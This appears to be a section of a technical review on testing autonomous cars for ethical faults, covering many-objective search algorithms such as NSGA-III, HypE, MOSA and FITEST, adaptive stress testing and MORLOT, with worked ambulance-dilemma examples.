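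The experiment was a fairly easy test for both methods. Hawkins and Alexander used only the seven easiest to trigger of the 20 faults they had seeded, and a fifth of the random maps each revealed all seven. The car also had unintended defects. About a third of runs ended in an accident even without a seeded fault, and such an accident could be logged under a seeded fault that had not caused it. The clearest gain was for two faults that occur only during overtaking, which the coverage-guided maps revealed 16 percentage points more often. Those maps had longer routes, so the gain probably came from the car overtaking more often.

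A later study in the CARLA simulator, *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), deals with the unplanned defects by running the same 100 situations with and without the seeded faults and counting only the additional failures as detections.

A tester could seed ethical faults similarly, for example by swapping two of the car's priorities so that it puts protecting parked cars above making way for the ambulance. But the stricter pair count is certain to do well on swapped priorities, because it is designed around them. A fair test would also include faults that depend on something else, such as a car that fails to make way for ambulances only when a cyclist is nearby.

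### Whether coverage predicts fault detection

Studies of ordinary software have much larger samples of real faults. In *Exploring the Interaction of Code Coverage and Non-Coverage Objectives*, Fontes, Gay and Feldt (2025) generated tests for 93 real faults from 14 Java projects. They compared *branch coverage*, the share of outcomes at the program's decision points that the tests trigger, with more direct goals, such as causing as many kinds of error (exceptions) as possible or producing varied outputs. They also tested combinations of coverage and one other goal. For each fault and each goal or combination, they generated ten test suites with three minutes of search per class (a unit of Java code) and ten more with five minutes.

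| Target | Faults found, 3 min / 5 min | Average chance that a suite finds a given fault, 3 min / 5 min |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 28 / 32 | 24% / 26% |
| Exceptions | 23 / 28 | 4% / 6% |
| Varied outputs | 27 / 31 | 9% / 13% |
| Coverage and exceptions | 30 / 35 | 27% / 30% |
| Coverage and varied outputs | 35 / 33 | 28% / 31% |
| Coverage and long running time | 34 / 39 | 25% / 28% |

Leaving out coverage made suites much less likely to find faults. A suite generated only to trigger exceptions had a 4% chance of finding a given fault after three minutes of search, compared with 27% when coverage was also a goal. Adding a second goal to coverage helped much less, and the improvement in the chance of detection was not statistically significant. Some of that improvement may come from suite size, since suites for coverage and exceptions contained about 23 tests on average and those for coverage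 alone about 18. Even the best combination missed 54 of the 93 faults. Fontes and colleagues conclude that tests need coverage to find faults, but that coverage doesn't ensure they use the inputs that trigger those faults.

The branch coverage numbers don't carry over to ethical testing, because branch coverage needs access to the code and executing a line of code is very different from facing a moral choice. The reasoning mostly still applies, since tests cannot reveal a car's wrong preference between two actions unless some scenario offers both, and even that scenario may be too mild to reveal the fault. Fontes and colleagues also found that a count of exceptions gives a search little guidance on where to find more, and that coverage can occasionally provide that guidance. The violation score also gives little guidance wherever it is flat.

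One way to use both is to keep the scenario with the highest violation score for each of the 13 pairs, much as *LawBreaker* keeps the closest attempt for each way of breaking a traffic law. The search would then keep looking for more revealing versions of a choice it had already tested, and scenarios for a pair with an easily triggered fault could not replace those for the other twelve in the suite.

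## How many-objective search creates ethical dilemmas

A car can have two competing actions available and still face an easy choice. Scraping a bumper is better than hitting a pedestrian under almost any ethical model, so a scenario that offers both is of little use for testing the model. Testers need scenarios where the best options are nearly equal.

### A tie in the ethical model

The ambulance example has such a street if harms add up. Damaging one parked car is worth −0.5, so damaging two is worth −1, the same as blocking the ambulance. Suppose the car must either block the ambulance or scrape parked cars to make way, and that it always makes way.

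| Parked cars damaged by making way | Value of making way | Value of blocking | Gap between the two | Shortfall of this car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

At a tolerance of 0.4, the car fails on the last two streets, where it damages three or four cars to let the ambulance past. A search for violations would head for the bottom row, while a search for dilemmas would minimise the gap between the two best actions:

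$$G(s) = Obj(a_1, s) - Obj(a_2, s)$$

Here $a_1$ is the best action available in scenario *s* and $a_2$ is the second best. The gap is zero on the street with two parked cars.

A dilemma is a weak test of the car. If the car takes either of the two best actions, its shortfall is at most *G*, so it passes whenever *G* is within the tolerance. It can then fail only by taking a third, worse action, such as driving into a pedestrian.

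The same street is a strong test of the model because the tie depends on the exact values. A stakeholder might think the car should obviously scrape the two parked cars. If harms add up, she must think that damaging one car is less than half as bad as blocking the ambulance, so the value of −0.5 is too harsh. If she would give the same answer for twenty cars, she probably doesn't accept that harms add up, and a strict ranking would fit her view better. Asking her whether the car should hit a pedestrian to avoid damaging a bumper would rule out far fewer models, since nearly all of them lead to the same choice.

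To find a dilemma, the tester has to require both a small gap and a negative value for the best action, which means that every option does some harm or breaks some duty. Without the second requirement, the search could return a case where the car can pull into either of two free spaces. Both actions are worth 0, so the gap is zero, but nobody would hesitate between them.

### One objective for each charged action

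Akintunde and colleagues propose giving each ethically charged action its own objective, which measures how far a scenario is from triggering that action. The search then looks for scenarios close to triggering several incompatible actions at once. A tester could also search directly for the smallest gap.

These distances don't depend on the values in the ethical model, so the search can find conflicts between actions that the model cannot rank, for which *G* is undefined. Separate objectives also make the results more varied, since a search for the smallest gap would keep returning whichever tie is easiest to produce.

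Akintunde and colleagues don't define the distances. For the ambulance, the tester could use the number of seconds until the ambulance has to brake behind the car, the car's smallest gap to a parked car, and its smallest gap to a pedestrian. To put seconds and metres on one scale, the tester can replace each distance *x* with *x*/(*x* + 1), which lies between 0 and 1. A gap of 1 metre becomes 0.5, and a gap of 3 metres becomes 0.75.

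A car that has stopped in front of the ambulance, 20 cm from a parked car and half a metre from a pedestrian, is close to triggering all three actions. It cannot trigger all of them, because if it scrapes past the parked car to get out of the way, it no longer blocks the ambulance.

These distances can mislead the search in two ways. First, a small distance doesn't always mean a conflict, since cars on narrow streets often pass within 20 cm of each other. Second, the distances come from what the car actually did, so they can lead the search to the car's tipping point, where a small change in the scenario makes it choose differently. Suppose the car makes way for the ambulance if doing so damages up to three parked cars, but blocks it if doing so would damage four. Its tipping point is between three and four cars, but under the model the two options tie at two. On the street with three parked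 cars, the car's choice is therefore a violation with a shortfall of 0.5, not a dilemma.

To find the model's ties, the tester must measure how close each action is to being one of the best *options*, whatever the car chose. This requires simulating alternatives, as the violation score does. The wording in the King's paper, "how far candidate tests are from taking different ethically-charged actions", fits either kind of measurement.

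### Why dominance fails with many objectives

Once each scenario has several distances, the search needs a way to decide which scenarios to keep. Adding the distances up would require someone to decide how many metres from a pedestrian count as much as a second of delay. Srinivas and Deb (1994) point out that the solution from such a weighted sum depends largely on the weights. An unweighted sum also gives the same score to a scenario with distances of 0 and 1, which triggers one action and is far from the other, and a scenario with distances of 0.5 and 0.5.

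*Pareto dominance* compares scenarios without weighting the objectives. One scenario dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The distances below are invented and range from 0 (the scenario triggers the action) to 1 (the scenario is far from triggering it).

| Street | Blocking the ambulance | Damaging a car | Hitting a pedestrian | Mounting the kerb |
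|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic jam | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Tight street | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Wider street | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Crossing | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the tester uses only the first three objectives, the tight street dominates the wider one, because it is closer to triggering all three actions. No street dominates the traffic jam, where the car is stuck in front of the ambulance, because no other street has a distance of 0 for blocking. When the tester adds the kerb as a fourth objective, the wider street is better than the tight one on that objective, and no street dominates any other, so the search has no basis for ranking the four.

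This happens more often as the number of objectives grows. With *m* independent objectives, the chance that one random scenario dominates another is only 1 in 2*ᵐ*. The expected number of undominated scenarios among *n* random ones follows from a simple recursion:

$$E_1(n) = 1, \qquad E_m(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{E_{m-1}(k)}{k}$$

When scenarios are sorted from best to worst on one objective, only the *k* − 1 scenarios ahead of the *k*-th can dominate it, and only if they also beat it on the other *m* − 1 objectives. Adding objectives therefore makes dominance rarer. Among 100 random scenarios, about 5 are undominated with two objectives, 14 with three, 44 with five and 94 with ten.

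Five of the six actions in the pair-coverage example are charged (all except pulling into a free space), so a search over them would have five objectives. The real share of undominated scenarios could be higher than these figures suggest, because moving closer to one action often means moving away from another. It could also be lower if some objectives rise and fall together.

Deb and Jain (2014), in *An Evolutionary Many-Objective Optimization Algorithm Using Reference-Point-Based Nondominated Sorting Approach, Part I*, explain that when a search has many objectives, undominated solutions fill most of the population, which leaves little room for new ones and slows progress. Crossover also works less well, because parents tend to be far apart when a small population is spread over many objectives, and their children then resemble neither parent. Because of these problems, researchers treat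 searches with four or more objectives as a separate class, called *many-objective optimisation*.

### NSGA-II and NSGA-III

Akintunde and colleagues suggest three algorithms for the dilemma search: NSGA-II, HypE and MOSA. NSGA-II comes from Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*. Each generation has five steps:

1. Combine the current population of *N* scenarios with *N* children, so that good parents can survive.
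2. Count how many other scenarios dominate each one. Those with a count of zero form the first *front*.
3. Set the first front aside and reduce the counts of the scenarios its members dominate. Those whose count falls to zero form the second front. Continue until every scenario belongs to a front.
4. Fill the next population with whole fronts, starting from the first, until a front no longer fits.
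5. Fill the remaining places with the scenarios from that front that have the fewest close neighbours.

For the last step, the algorithm sorts the front by each objective in turn. For each scenario, it takes the difference between the objective's values for the scenarios just before and just after it, and divides this by the objective's full range on the front. The sum over all objectives is the scenario's *crowding distance*. A scenario with the lowest or highest value on any objective gets an infinite crowding distance, so the algorithm selects it ahead of scenarios with no extreme values. The algorithm also uses crowding distance to break ties when it selects parents from the same front.

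With many objectives, most scenarios land in the first non-dominated front, so selection depends almost entirely on crowding distance. *IGD Indicator-based Evolutionary Algorithm for Many-objective Optimization Problems* (2018) explains that solutions far from each other are generally also far from the best possible trade-offs, so a search that selects for spread can stall or even move away from those trade-offs.

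NSGA-II can also make dilemmas harder to find because it is designed to preserve extremes, and a dilemma lies between them, at a moderate or small distance from several actions at once. The traffic jam in the table, for example, gets an infinite crowding distance because it has the lowest distance for blocking, although the car there has no other action within reach.

The King's paper names NSGA-II but cites Deb and Jain's article, which introduced NSGA-III. Akintunde and colleagues may therefore have meant NSGA-III, which would suit their purpose better.

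NSGA-III keeps the sorting into fronts but replaces crowding with a set of *reference points*. These are target mixes of the objectives, which the tester can either choose or have the algorithm space evenly. With *M* objectives and *p* divisions along each, even spacing gives

$$H = \binom{M+p-1}{p}$$

points. After putting the objectives on a common scale, the algorithm draws a line from the ideal point, where every distance is as small as any scenario has achieved, through each reference point. It assigns each scenario to the nearest line. To fill the remaining places in the population, it repeatedly picks the reference point with the fewest scenarios so far and adds one from the last front that belongs to it. If the point has no scenario yet, the algorithm adds the one closest to the line.

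A tester can use the reference points to direct the search toward particular conflicts. With five charged actions and three divisions, the formula gives 35 points. Ten of them have the form (0, 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓) in some order, with two small distances and three equal larger ones. There is one such point for each pair of actions, so a tester who supplies only these ten gives the search a separate target for every pairwise conflict. A conflict among all five actions would need the point (⅕, ⅕, ⅕, ⅕, ⅕). This use is an extrapolation from the algorithm's design, since Deb and Jain had no ethical application in mind.

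Even spacing requires many more points as the number of objectives grows. The formula gives 6,435 points for eight objectives with eight divisions (the article gives 5,040), and NSGA-III uses a population about as large as the number of points. Deb and Jain avoid this by using two coarser layers with 156 points in total. At one minute per driving simulation, a generation of 156 scenarios would still take more than two and a half hours.

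Deb and Jain tested NSGA-III mainly on mathematical functions with 3 to 15 objectives and report satisfactory results on all of them. A competing algorithm, MOEA/D, did consistently better on one family of functions. These functions take almost no time to evaluate, so the results don't show how well NSGA-III would work in a driving simulator, where only a few hundred runs are possible.

### HypE

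HypE scores a whole set of scenarios instead of comparing them in pairs. The score is the set's *hypervolume*, which Rostami and Neri define in *A fast hypervolume driven selection mechanism for many-objective optimisation problems* as the size of the dominated objective space. With two objectives, such as the distances for blocking the ambulance and damaging a car, the hypervolume is an area measured from the worst corner, where both distances equal 1.

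The tight street, at (0.2, 0.1), dominates a rectangle of area 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the traffic jam, at (0, 0.9), dominates one of area 1 × 0.1 = 0.10. The rectangles overlap by 0.08, so together they cover 0.74. Dropping the tight street would reduce this total by 0.64, compared with only 0.02 for the traffic jam. HypE therefore strongly favors keeping the tight street, which is close to both actions, while NSGA-II does not.

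Bader and Zitzler (2011), in *HypE*, call the hypervolume the only known measure of a set's quality that always agrees with Pareto dominance, so a set that entirely dominates another also has the larger hypervolume. Calculating it exactly becomes very slow with many objectives, so HypE estimates it by drawing random points in the objective space and checking which scenarios dominate them. The version described in Optuna's *HypE Sampler* uses 4,096 points by default and gives priority to the scenarios that contribute most to the hypervolume. The estimate adds no driving simulations because the algorithm only compares distances it already has.

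However, the preference for dilemmas depends on the scale. If the tester counted from (10, 10) instead of (1, 1), the traffic jam would contribute 1.82 instead of 0.02, and HypE would be more likely to keep it.

### MOSA and the need for a joint objective

MOSA was originally designed to test all the branches in a program's code. Ben Abdessalem (2019), in *Effective Testing Of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Using Evolutionary Algorithms*, explains how it differs from NSGA-II. For each unsatisfied objective, MOSA puts the test that comes closest to satisfying it in the first front, even if other tests dominate that test. It sorts the remaining tests in the usual way. MOSA archives any test that satisfies an objective and then concentrates the search on the remaining objectives.

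This works well for code, where one test can cover one branch and a second test another. With one objective per charged action, however, MOSA would find a street where the car blocks the ambulance, another where it scrapes a parked car, and a third where it hits a pedestrian, satisfying three objectives without producing a conflict. Once the street with the blocked ambulance was in the archive, the search would no longer be guided toward streets where the car comes close to blocking the ambulance. MOSA also ranks a test that satisfies one objective above a test that comes close to several, although coming close to several is what makes a test a good candidate for a dilemma.

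The solution is to make the conflict itself an objective. For two actions *a* and *b* with distances $d_a$ and $d_b$, the simplest joint objective is the larger of the two:

$$J_{ab}(s) = \max\big(d_a(s),\ d_b(s)\big)$$

On the joint objective of blocking the ambulance and damaging a car, the tight street scores 0.2 and the traffic jam scores 0.9, so MOSA would now prefer the tight street. Five ethically charged actions give ten joint objectives, one for each pair. The tester wants to satisfy these one at a time, because that produces one example of each conflict.

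The distances must still measure which actions the car could take, not which one it takes. If $d_a$ reached zero only when the car took action *a*, then $J_{ab}$ could never reach zero for two incompatible actions, and MOSA would never count the conflict as found.

### FITEST and conflicts between driving functions

The closest experiment to this construction is about safety. In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (2018), Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues extended MOSA into an algorithm called FITEST and tried it on self-driving systems from IEE, a Luxembourg company that supplies sensors to carmakers. Akintunde and colleagues cite this work as an example of steering a search towards undesired interactions.

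The system, SafeDrive, has four features. Cruise control follows the car ahead, sign recognition obeys traffic signs, pedestrian protection brakes for people, and emergency braking brakes for other objects. Each feature sends its own commands to the brakes and the throttle, and an integration component selects which commands take effect. These commands can conflict. If the car ahead speeds up to get through a light that is about to turn red, cruise control sends a command to accelerate while sign recognition sends a command to brake.

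A *feature interaction failure* occurs when the complete system breaks a safety requirement that the responsible feature would have met on its own. The five requirements were to avoid hitting pedestrians, avoid hitting cars, stop at stop signs, respect the speed limit, and keep a safe distance from the car ahead. The search could change the positions and speeds of the two cars and a pedestrian, the pedestrian's walking direction, the position of a traffic sign, and the amount of fog.

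FITEST combines three kinds of distance:

- The *coverage distance* measures how far a run is from reaching a particular branch of the integration component's code.
- The *unsafe overriding distance* measures how far the component is from replacing a feature's command with a less safe one, such as braking more gently than pedestrian protection ordered.
- The *failure distance* measures how far the car is from breaking a requirement, such as the distance to the pedestrian.

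With these scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and written as *B*, *U* and *F*, the objective for one branch and one requirement is

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} 2 + B & \text{if the run has not reached the branch} \\ 1 + U & \text{if it has, but without an unsafe override} \\ F & \text{if it has reached the branch with an unsafe override} \end{cases}$$

FITEST calculates this at every time step and keeps the lowest value. The search has to reach the branch, then produce an unsafe override there, then break the requirement. It repeats this for every combination of branch and requirement, because nobody knows in advance where the failures are.

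Ben Abdessalem and colleagues also changed MOSA to reduce the number of simulations. MOSA normally keeps a population of a fixed size, and in a preliminary trial with 50 tests, ten generations took more than 24 hours. FITEST keeps only the test closest to each unmet objective, so its population tends to shrink as the search meets more objectives. It starts with as many tests as there are objectives and spreads them out as much as possible. When crossover or mutation produces an impossible scenario, such as one in which the leading car is behind, FITEST replaces the values responsible with new random ones.

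The researchers applied FITEST to two versions of SafeDrive with different rules for resolving conflicts between features. They compared the full objective with two simpler ones, using the same search algorithm each time. One baseline used only the coverage distance, and the other used the coverage and failure distances. They ran each combination 20 times for 12 hours, which came to 60 days of computing. These are the average numbers of failures found:

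| Objective | SafeDrive1 | SafeDrive2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three distances | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Coverage and failure | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Coverage only | 0.4 | 1.8 |

The full objective found more than twice as many failures as either baseline, and the difference was statistically significant from the third hour on. The failure counts levelled off after about ten hours, so a longer search would probably not have closed the gap. Every run, including those that found almost no failures, reached all the branches of the integration component, so running every rule for resolving conflicts was not enough to show that a rule was wrong.

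The researchers then picked four of the failures at random and showed them to IEE's experts. The experts agreed that the failures came from interactions between features, said they hadn't known about them, and identified changes to the integration component that would prevent them. This is good evidence that the search found real defects, although four cases are a small sample.

The experiment compared only objectives, and it shows that the choice of objective matters a great deal. It cannot show that a many-objective algorithm was necessary, because it included no runs with NSGA-III, HypE or random testing.

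### From features to duties

The layered structure of FITEST's objective carries over well to moral conflicts. For a pair of charged actions, a tester could define

$$\Delta_{ab} = \begin{cases} 2 + P & \text{if the car cannot take either action at will} \\ 1 + R & \text{if it can, but a third option is better than both} \\ T & \text{if } a \text{ and } b \text{ are the two best options} \end{cases}$$

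where *P* is the distance to a scenario that makes both actions possible, *R* is how much better the third option is than the better of *a* and *b*, and *T* is the difference in value between *a* and *b*, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1. On a street without parked cars, the pair "block or scrape" would score above 2. If there are parked cars but also a free space, it would score between 1 and 2. Once the free space is gone, the score depends on the gap in value, and it reaches zero when making way damages exactly two cars.

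This objective is only an untested sketch. If the model cannot rank *a* and *b*, they have no difference in value, so the tester could count the scenario as a dilemma once no available option is better than either.

FITEST's results are harder to apply to ethical dilemmas. Each of its objectives concerns one requirement, and in each failure the complete system broke a requirement that one of its parts could have met, so IEE's engineers could repair the rules. On the street with two parked cars, no repair to the autonomous car would avoid harm, and only the ethical model can be corrected. FITEST is therefore closer to a search for violations than to a search for dilemmas. Its "interactions" are between features of the car, whereas Akintunde and colleagues want interactions between test objectives.

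FITEST also uses the code of the integration component and the commands from each feature. A black-box tester has access to neither, so only the failure distance would remain. In the experiment, even a search with both the failure and coverage distances found fewer than half as many failures as a search with the full objective.

The unsafe overriding distance also benefits from SafeDrive's requirements, which make clear which commands are safer. Braking harder counts as safer than braking gently, as does accelerating less rather than more. When ethical duties compete, the ranking depends on which duty the tester has in mind. For example, moving further aside for the ambulance may bring the car closer to a pedestrian.

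### The game-theoretic alternative

Akintunde and colleagues also mention game-theoretic formulations, in which the program would build scenarios that lead to an expected equilibrium. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own choice. They propose this in one sentence, which doesn't specify the players, the payoffs or an algorithm. The article they cite, by Gogoll and colleagues, is about ethical deliberation in software development.

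Suppose two cars are blocking the ambulance, and it can get past if either car makes room by scraping a parked vehicle. A car that scrapes gets −0.5. A car that waits gets 0 if the other makes room and −1 if neither does. If the other car waits half the time, waiting is worth −0.5 on average, the same as scraping. It is therefore an equilibrium for each car to choose at random with equal odds, which leaves the ambulance blocked a quarter of the time.

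In any equilibrium where a player chooses at random between actions, those actions must have the same expected value, or the player would always take the better one. If the payoffs come from the ethical model, such an equilibrium is also a tie in that model. Testers could use this to find dilemmas that depend on what other drivers do, which a search with scripted traffic would miss. But the game also has two equilibria without a tie, in which one car always scrapes and the other always waits. A tester would have to justify expecting the random one instead. Real streets also have many more players and choices than this example.

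### Rare dilemmas and everyday conflicts

Many people object to testing cars with dilemmas. A car may drive for years without having to choose whom to hit, and that choice reveals little about how it drives around cyclists in ordinary traffic. Time spent on such cases could be spent on preventing accidents.

*(De)constructing ethics for autonomous cars* (Berendt, 2020) reports objections of this kind from audiences at four scientific meetings. Berendt showed them the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose between two fatal outcomes of an unavoidable crash, and asked them to criticise it. One participant called such research the "wrong priority" and wanted it to focus on making normal behaviour as safe as possible. Another thought the main question should be how to prevent accidents. Others rejected the choice of two outcomes and proposed speed limits, separate roads, public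 transport, or a car that simply stops. Berendt gathered only 27 remarks from people who chose to speak up, so we can't infer how common these objections are.

Berendt finds it hard to disagree with the goal of overall safety, but she sees the remarks about priorities as a way to avoid ethical responsibility. She considers whether a car could simply stop. Faster object recognition and better brakes may shorten the stopping distance, but they won't reduce it to zero, and a car that stopped almost instantly could cause a pile-up behind it. Better technology would make crashes less frequent, but it wouldn't remove the decisions that come before them.

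A dilemma doesn't have to be deadly. The search looks for a small gap in value between the best options, and that gap can be just as small when little is at stake. A car may have to choose between holding up an ambulance for two seconds and mounting an empty kerb, or between crowding a cyclist and crossing a solid line to give her more room. Conflicts like these probably arise every day, although this claim is based on common experience rather than a count. A tester would also learn more about ordinary driving from them than from a choice between two deaths. Annotators disagreed with each other in the comparison by Chang and colleagues, which suggests that people find some driving decisions hard to settle even when they aren't a matter of life or death.

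The objection still matters for how testers set up the search. If hitting a pedestrian is one of the objectives, much of the search will cover street scenarios in which someone could die. A tester interested in everyday conduct can leave out that objective or limit speeds so that only minor harm is possible.

The participants' complaint about having only two choices also suggests a way to check the results. In a simulator, the car can brake, wait or turn off, so the search has to find a street where none of these would avoid the harm. The search can make harm unavoidable just by starting the run too late, when the car is already moving too fast to stop. A tester can check for this by starting the same run, say, ten seconds earlier with a careful driver. If that driver avoids the conflict, the car's earlier driving deserves more attention than its final choice. If the careful driver still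 faces the dilemma, it depends on how events unfold over time, which is easier to control with a method that chooses events step by step.

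## How reinforcement learning finds the events that lead to a dilemma

An ambulance dilemma can depend on timing that nobody can set in advance, because a scenario that fixes every event before the run has to be written without knowing what the car will do. For example, a scenario might have a delivery van take the last free space at the kerb after four seconds. If the car has pulled into that space after three seconds, no conflict arises. The search can move the van's arrival to two seconds, but the car may then brake sooner and stop beside a different gap.

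A program that chooses events during the run can base each choice on where the car is heading. Testers can train such a program with *reinforcement learning*, in which it tries out choices, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually favours those that lead to a higher total reward. The program controls the car's surroundings, while the car drives itself.

### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) describes a reinforcement learning method that looks for the most likely path to a failure. At each step the learner picks a *disturbance*, which can be anything random in the environment, such as a gust of wind or the movement of a pedestrian. The system under test reacts, and the learner picks again. Likelihood matters because failures are almost always possible. For example, an oncoming driver can swerve into the car's lane at the last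 moment, but the car's developers would learn very little from a list of such crashes.

Formally, the learner looks for

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{end-1}} \prod_{t} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{end} \in E$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the simulation at step *t*, $x_t$ is the disturbance, *p* is its probability (or probability density, for continuous quantities), and *E* is the set of target states. The reward that leads the learner there has three cases:

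$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a target state} \\ -d & \text{if it ends anywhere else} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every step before the end} \end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a fixed bonus, and *d* is a *miss distance*, which measures how close the run came to the target. Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, and the logarithms turn the product of probabilities into a sum. The bonus has to be large enough that reaching the target, even by an unlikely path, always gives a higher total reward than missing it.

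In the ambulance case, the target is a state in which the car must either block the ambulance or hit something. The probabilities below are invented, and the bonus is 100.

| What the car does | Event the learner chooses | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows beside a free space | A van takes the space | 0.2 | −1.6 |
| Moves forward to make room | Traffic ahead stops at a red light | 0.5 | −0.7 |
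| Starts to turn into a gap on the left | A pedestrian steps into the gap | 0.1 | −2.3 |
| Has no harmless option left | Run ends | | +100 |

The total is 95.4, and the chain has a probability of 1 in 100. The learner could instead choose two quiet steps, each with a probability of 0.7, and then a lorry jackknifing across the road, with a probability of 1 in 10,000. That run scores about 90.1, so training steers the learner towards the van, the light and the pedestrian. If *d* is the spare room in metres, a quiet run that ends with 3 metres at the kerb scores about −4.1.

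Lee and colleagues find such chains with *Monte Carlo tree search*. Each node of the tree is a sequence of events so far, and each branch is an event that could come next. At a node *s*, the program follows the branch *x* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}}$$

where *Q* estimates the total reward from that point on, *N*(*s*) counts visits to the node, and *N*(*s*, *x*) counts how often the program has tried the branch. The second term grows for neglected branches, and the constant *c* sets how much that matters. From time to time the program also adds a new branch.

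The simulator can remain a black box. The learner chooses a *seed*, a number that starts the simulator's random number generator, instead of choosing an event directly. The same seeds replay the same run only if the simulator has no other source of randomness. For example, the late messages that make some driving simulations vary from run to run would prevent an exact replay.

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. With two aircraft and 2,000 simulated runs per starting situation, the search found a near-collision from 18 of 100 starts. With three aircraft and 1,000 runs per start, it found one from 25 of 100. The starting positions already made a conflict likely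 and the learner then pushed towards one, so these figures are not failure rates. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network. The network found more probable failures than the tree search did, and found them more efficiently.

### From crashes to dilemmas

The method can target outcomes other than crashes. In *Using AST to Identify Paths to Ethical Dilemmas*, Reuel (2022) proposed targeting ethical dilemmas. The tester writes a set of ethical rules, such as "don't harm humans", and counts an action as unethical if it breaks any of them. An agent is in a dilemma if every action open to it breaks at least one rule. The learner then searches for the most likely sequence of events that leads to a dilemma. The purpose is to keep agents out of dilemmas, rather than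 to decide what they should do in one.

This is an early idea rather than a result. dblp lists the paper, by Reuel and three co-authors, in the programme of *SafeAI@AAAI 2022*, a workshop on AI safety. The talk's slides present a "toy simulator idea" with no baseline or numbers. According to the slides, the field still needs simulators for ethical decisions and well-defined rules for each context.

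Reuel's definition of a dilemma covers easy choices, such as whether to scrape a bumper or hit a pedestrian, as well as near-ties in the ethical model. A search for the most likely path would probably return many easy choices, because they need fewer coincidences than close ones. That is fine for someone who wants to prevent harm, but a tester who wants to examine the ethical model would have to add the near-tie condition to the search target.

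Reuel also points out that the setup does not account for the later effects of a decision. A car might pull into a bus bay without breaking any rule and then block a second ambulance.

A path to a dilemma doesn't show that the car did anything wrong, so the comparison with a careful driver is useful here too. An extension by Lee and colleagues could make this comparison part of the search, although they designed it for a different purpose. The extension runs two systems in parallel simulators with the same seeds and rewards the learner when the first system fails and the second does not. They compared ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it replaces, from 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 led to a near-collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. When they reversed the roles, 39 paths led to a near-collision with TCAS but not with ACAS X.

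A tester looking for ethical faults could put the car in one simulator and a careful driver in the other, then search for dilemmas that the careful driver avoids. The tester would examine the car's earlier decision at the point where the two runs diverge. However, the same random seed can produce different events once the two drivers are in different places. The careful driver may avoid the dilemma only because a pedestrian never stepped out, so the tester should replay the careful driver's run with the pedestrian added.

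Other researchers start from the dilemma itself. Chaudhari (2026), in *ERTS*, encodes given dilemmas as points in a 22-dimensional space and applies 17 kinds of change to them to measure how far an AI system's decision shifts. This tests whether the decision is stable but doesn't show how an agent would come to face the dilemma. Jones, Wray and Laird expect that deployed agents will inevitably meet situations where no course of action fully satisfies every rule and goal, and they study how an agent should then construct and justify a choice. If they are right, agents can avoid some dilemmas but will still need an ethical model for the rest.

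### MORLOT and many targets

Adaptive stress testing pursues one target at a time, but a car with several duties can face many different conflicts. Running a separate search for each wastes time on conflicts that cannot happen. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) presents MORLOT, a tool that shares one search budget among all the targets. It searches for violations of safety and functional requirements, not ethical faults.

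MORLOT keeps a separate table for each requirement. An entry in the table estimates how much reward a given change to the environment will eventually bring in a given situation. At each step, the program does the following:

1. Observe the situation: the car, the vehicle in front, a pedestrian, the weather, the fog and the light.
2. Find the requirement, among those not yet broken, that had the highest reward after the last change. This is the one the car seems closest to breaking.
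3. Make the change that this requirement's table rates best, or occasionally a random one.
4. Update every table with the reward for its own requirement.
5. If the car has broken a requirement, save the sequence of changes, keeping only the shortest sequence for each, and cross the requirement off.

The tables use *Q-learning*, whose standard update for requirement *i* is

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\big[w_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a') - Q_i(s,a)\big]$$

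Here *a* is the change to the environment, $w_i$ is the reward, and *s′* is the situation that follows. Ul Haq and colleagues set the learning rate α to 0.01 and the weight on future rewards γ to 0.9. The reward is 1 divided by the distance to a violation, such as the gap to the pedestrian, and 1,000,000 when the violation happens. Traffic lights are an exception, because CARLA only reports whether the car broke a rule. (As printed, the formula also rewards closeness to the lane's centre and to the destination, which is the reverse of a violation. The code may differ.)

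Ul Haq and colleagues tested Transfuser, a neural network that was then the highest-ranked public driving system on CARLA's leaderboard. Transfuser had to stay in its lane, avoid vehicles, pedestrians and fixed objects, reach its destination in time, and obey traffic lights. They compared MORLOT with random search, MOSA and FITEST on three types of road. Each method ran ten times on each type of road, for four hours per run, and the evaluation took more than 600 computing hours. The table gives the chance that a MORLOT run broke more of the six requirements than a run of the other method, with a tie counting as half.

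| MORLOT against | Straight road | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| FITEST | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| MOSA | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

All nine differences are statistically significant. MOSA and FITEST did no better than random search anywhere, and MOSA did significantly worse on the right turn.

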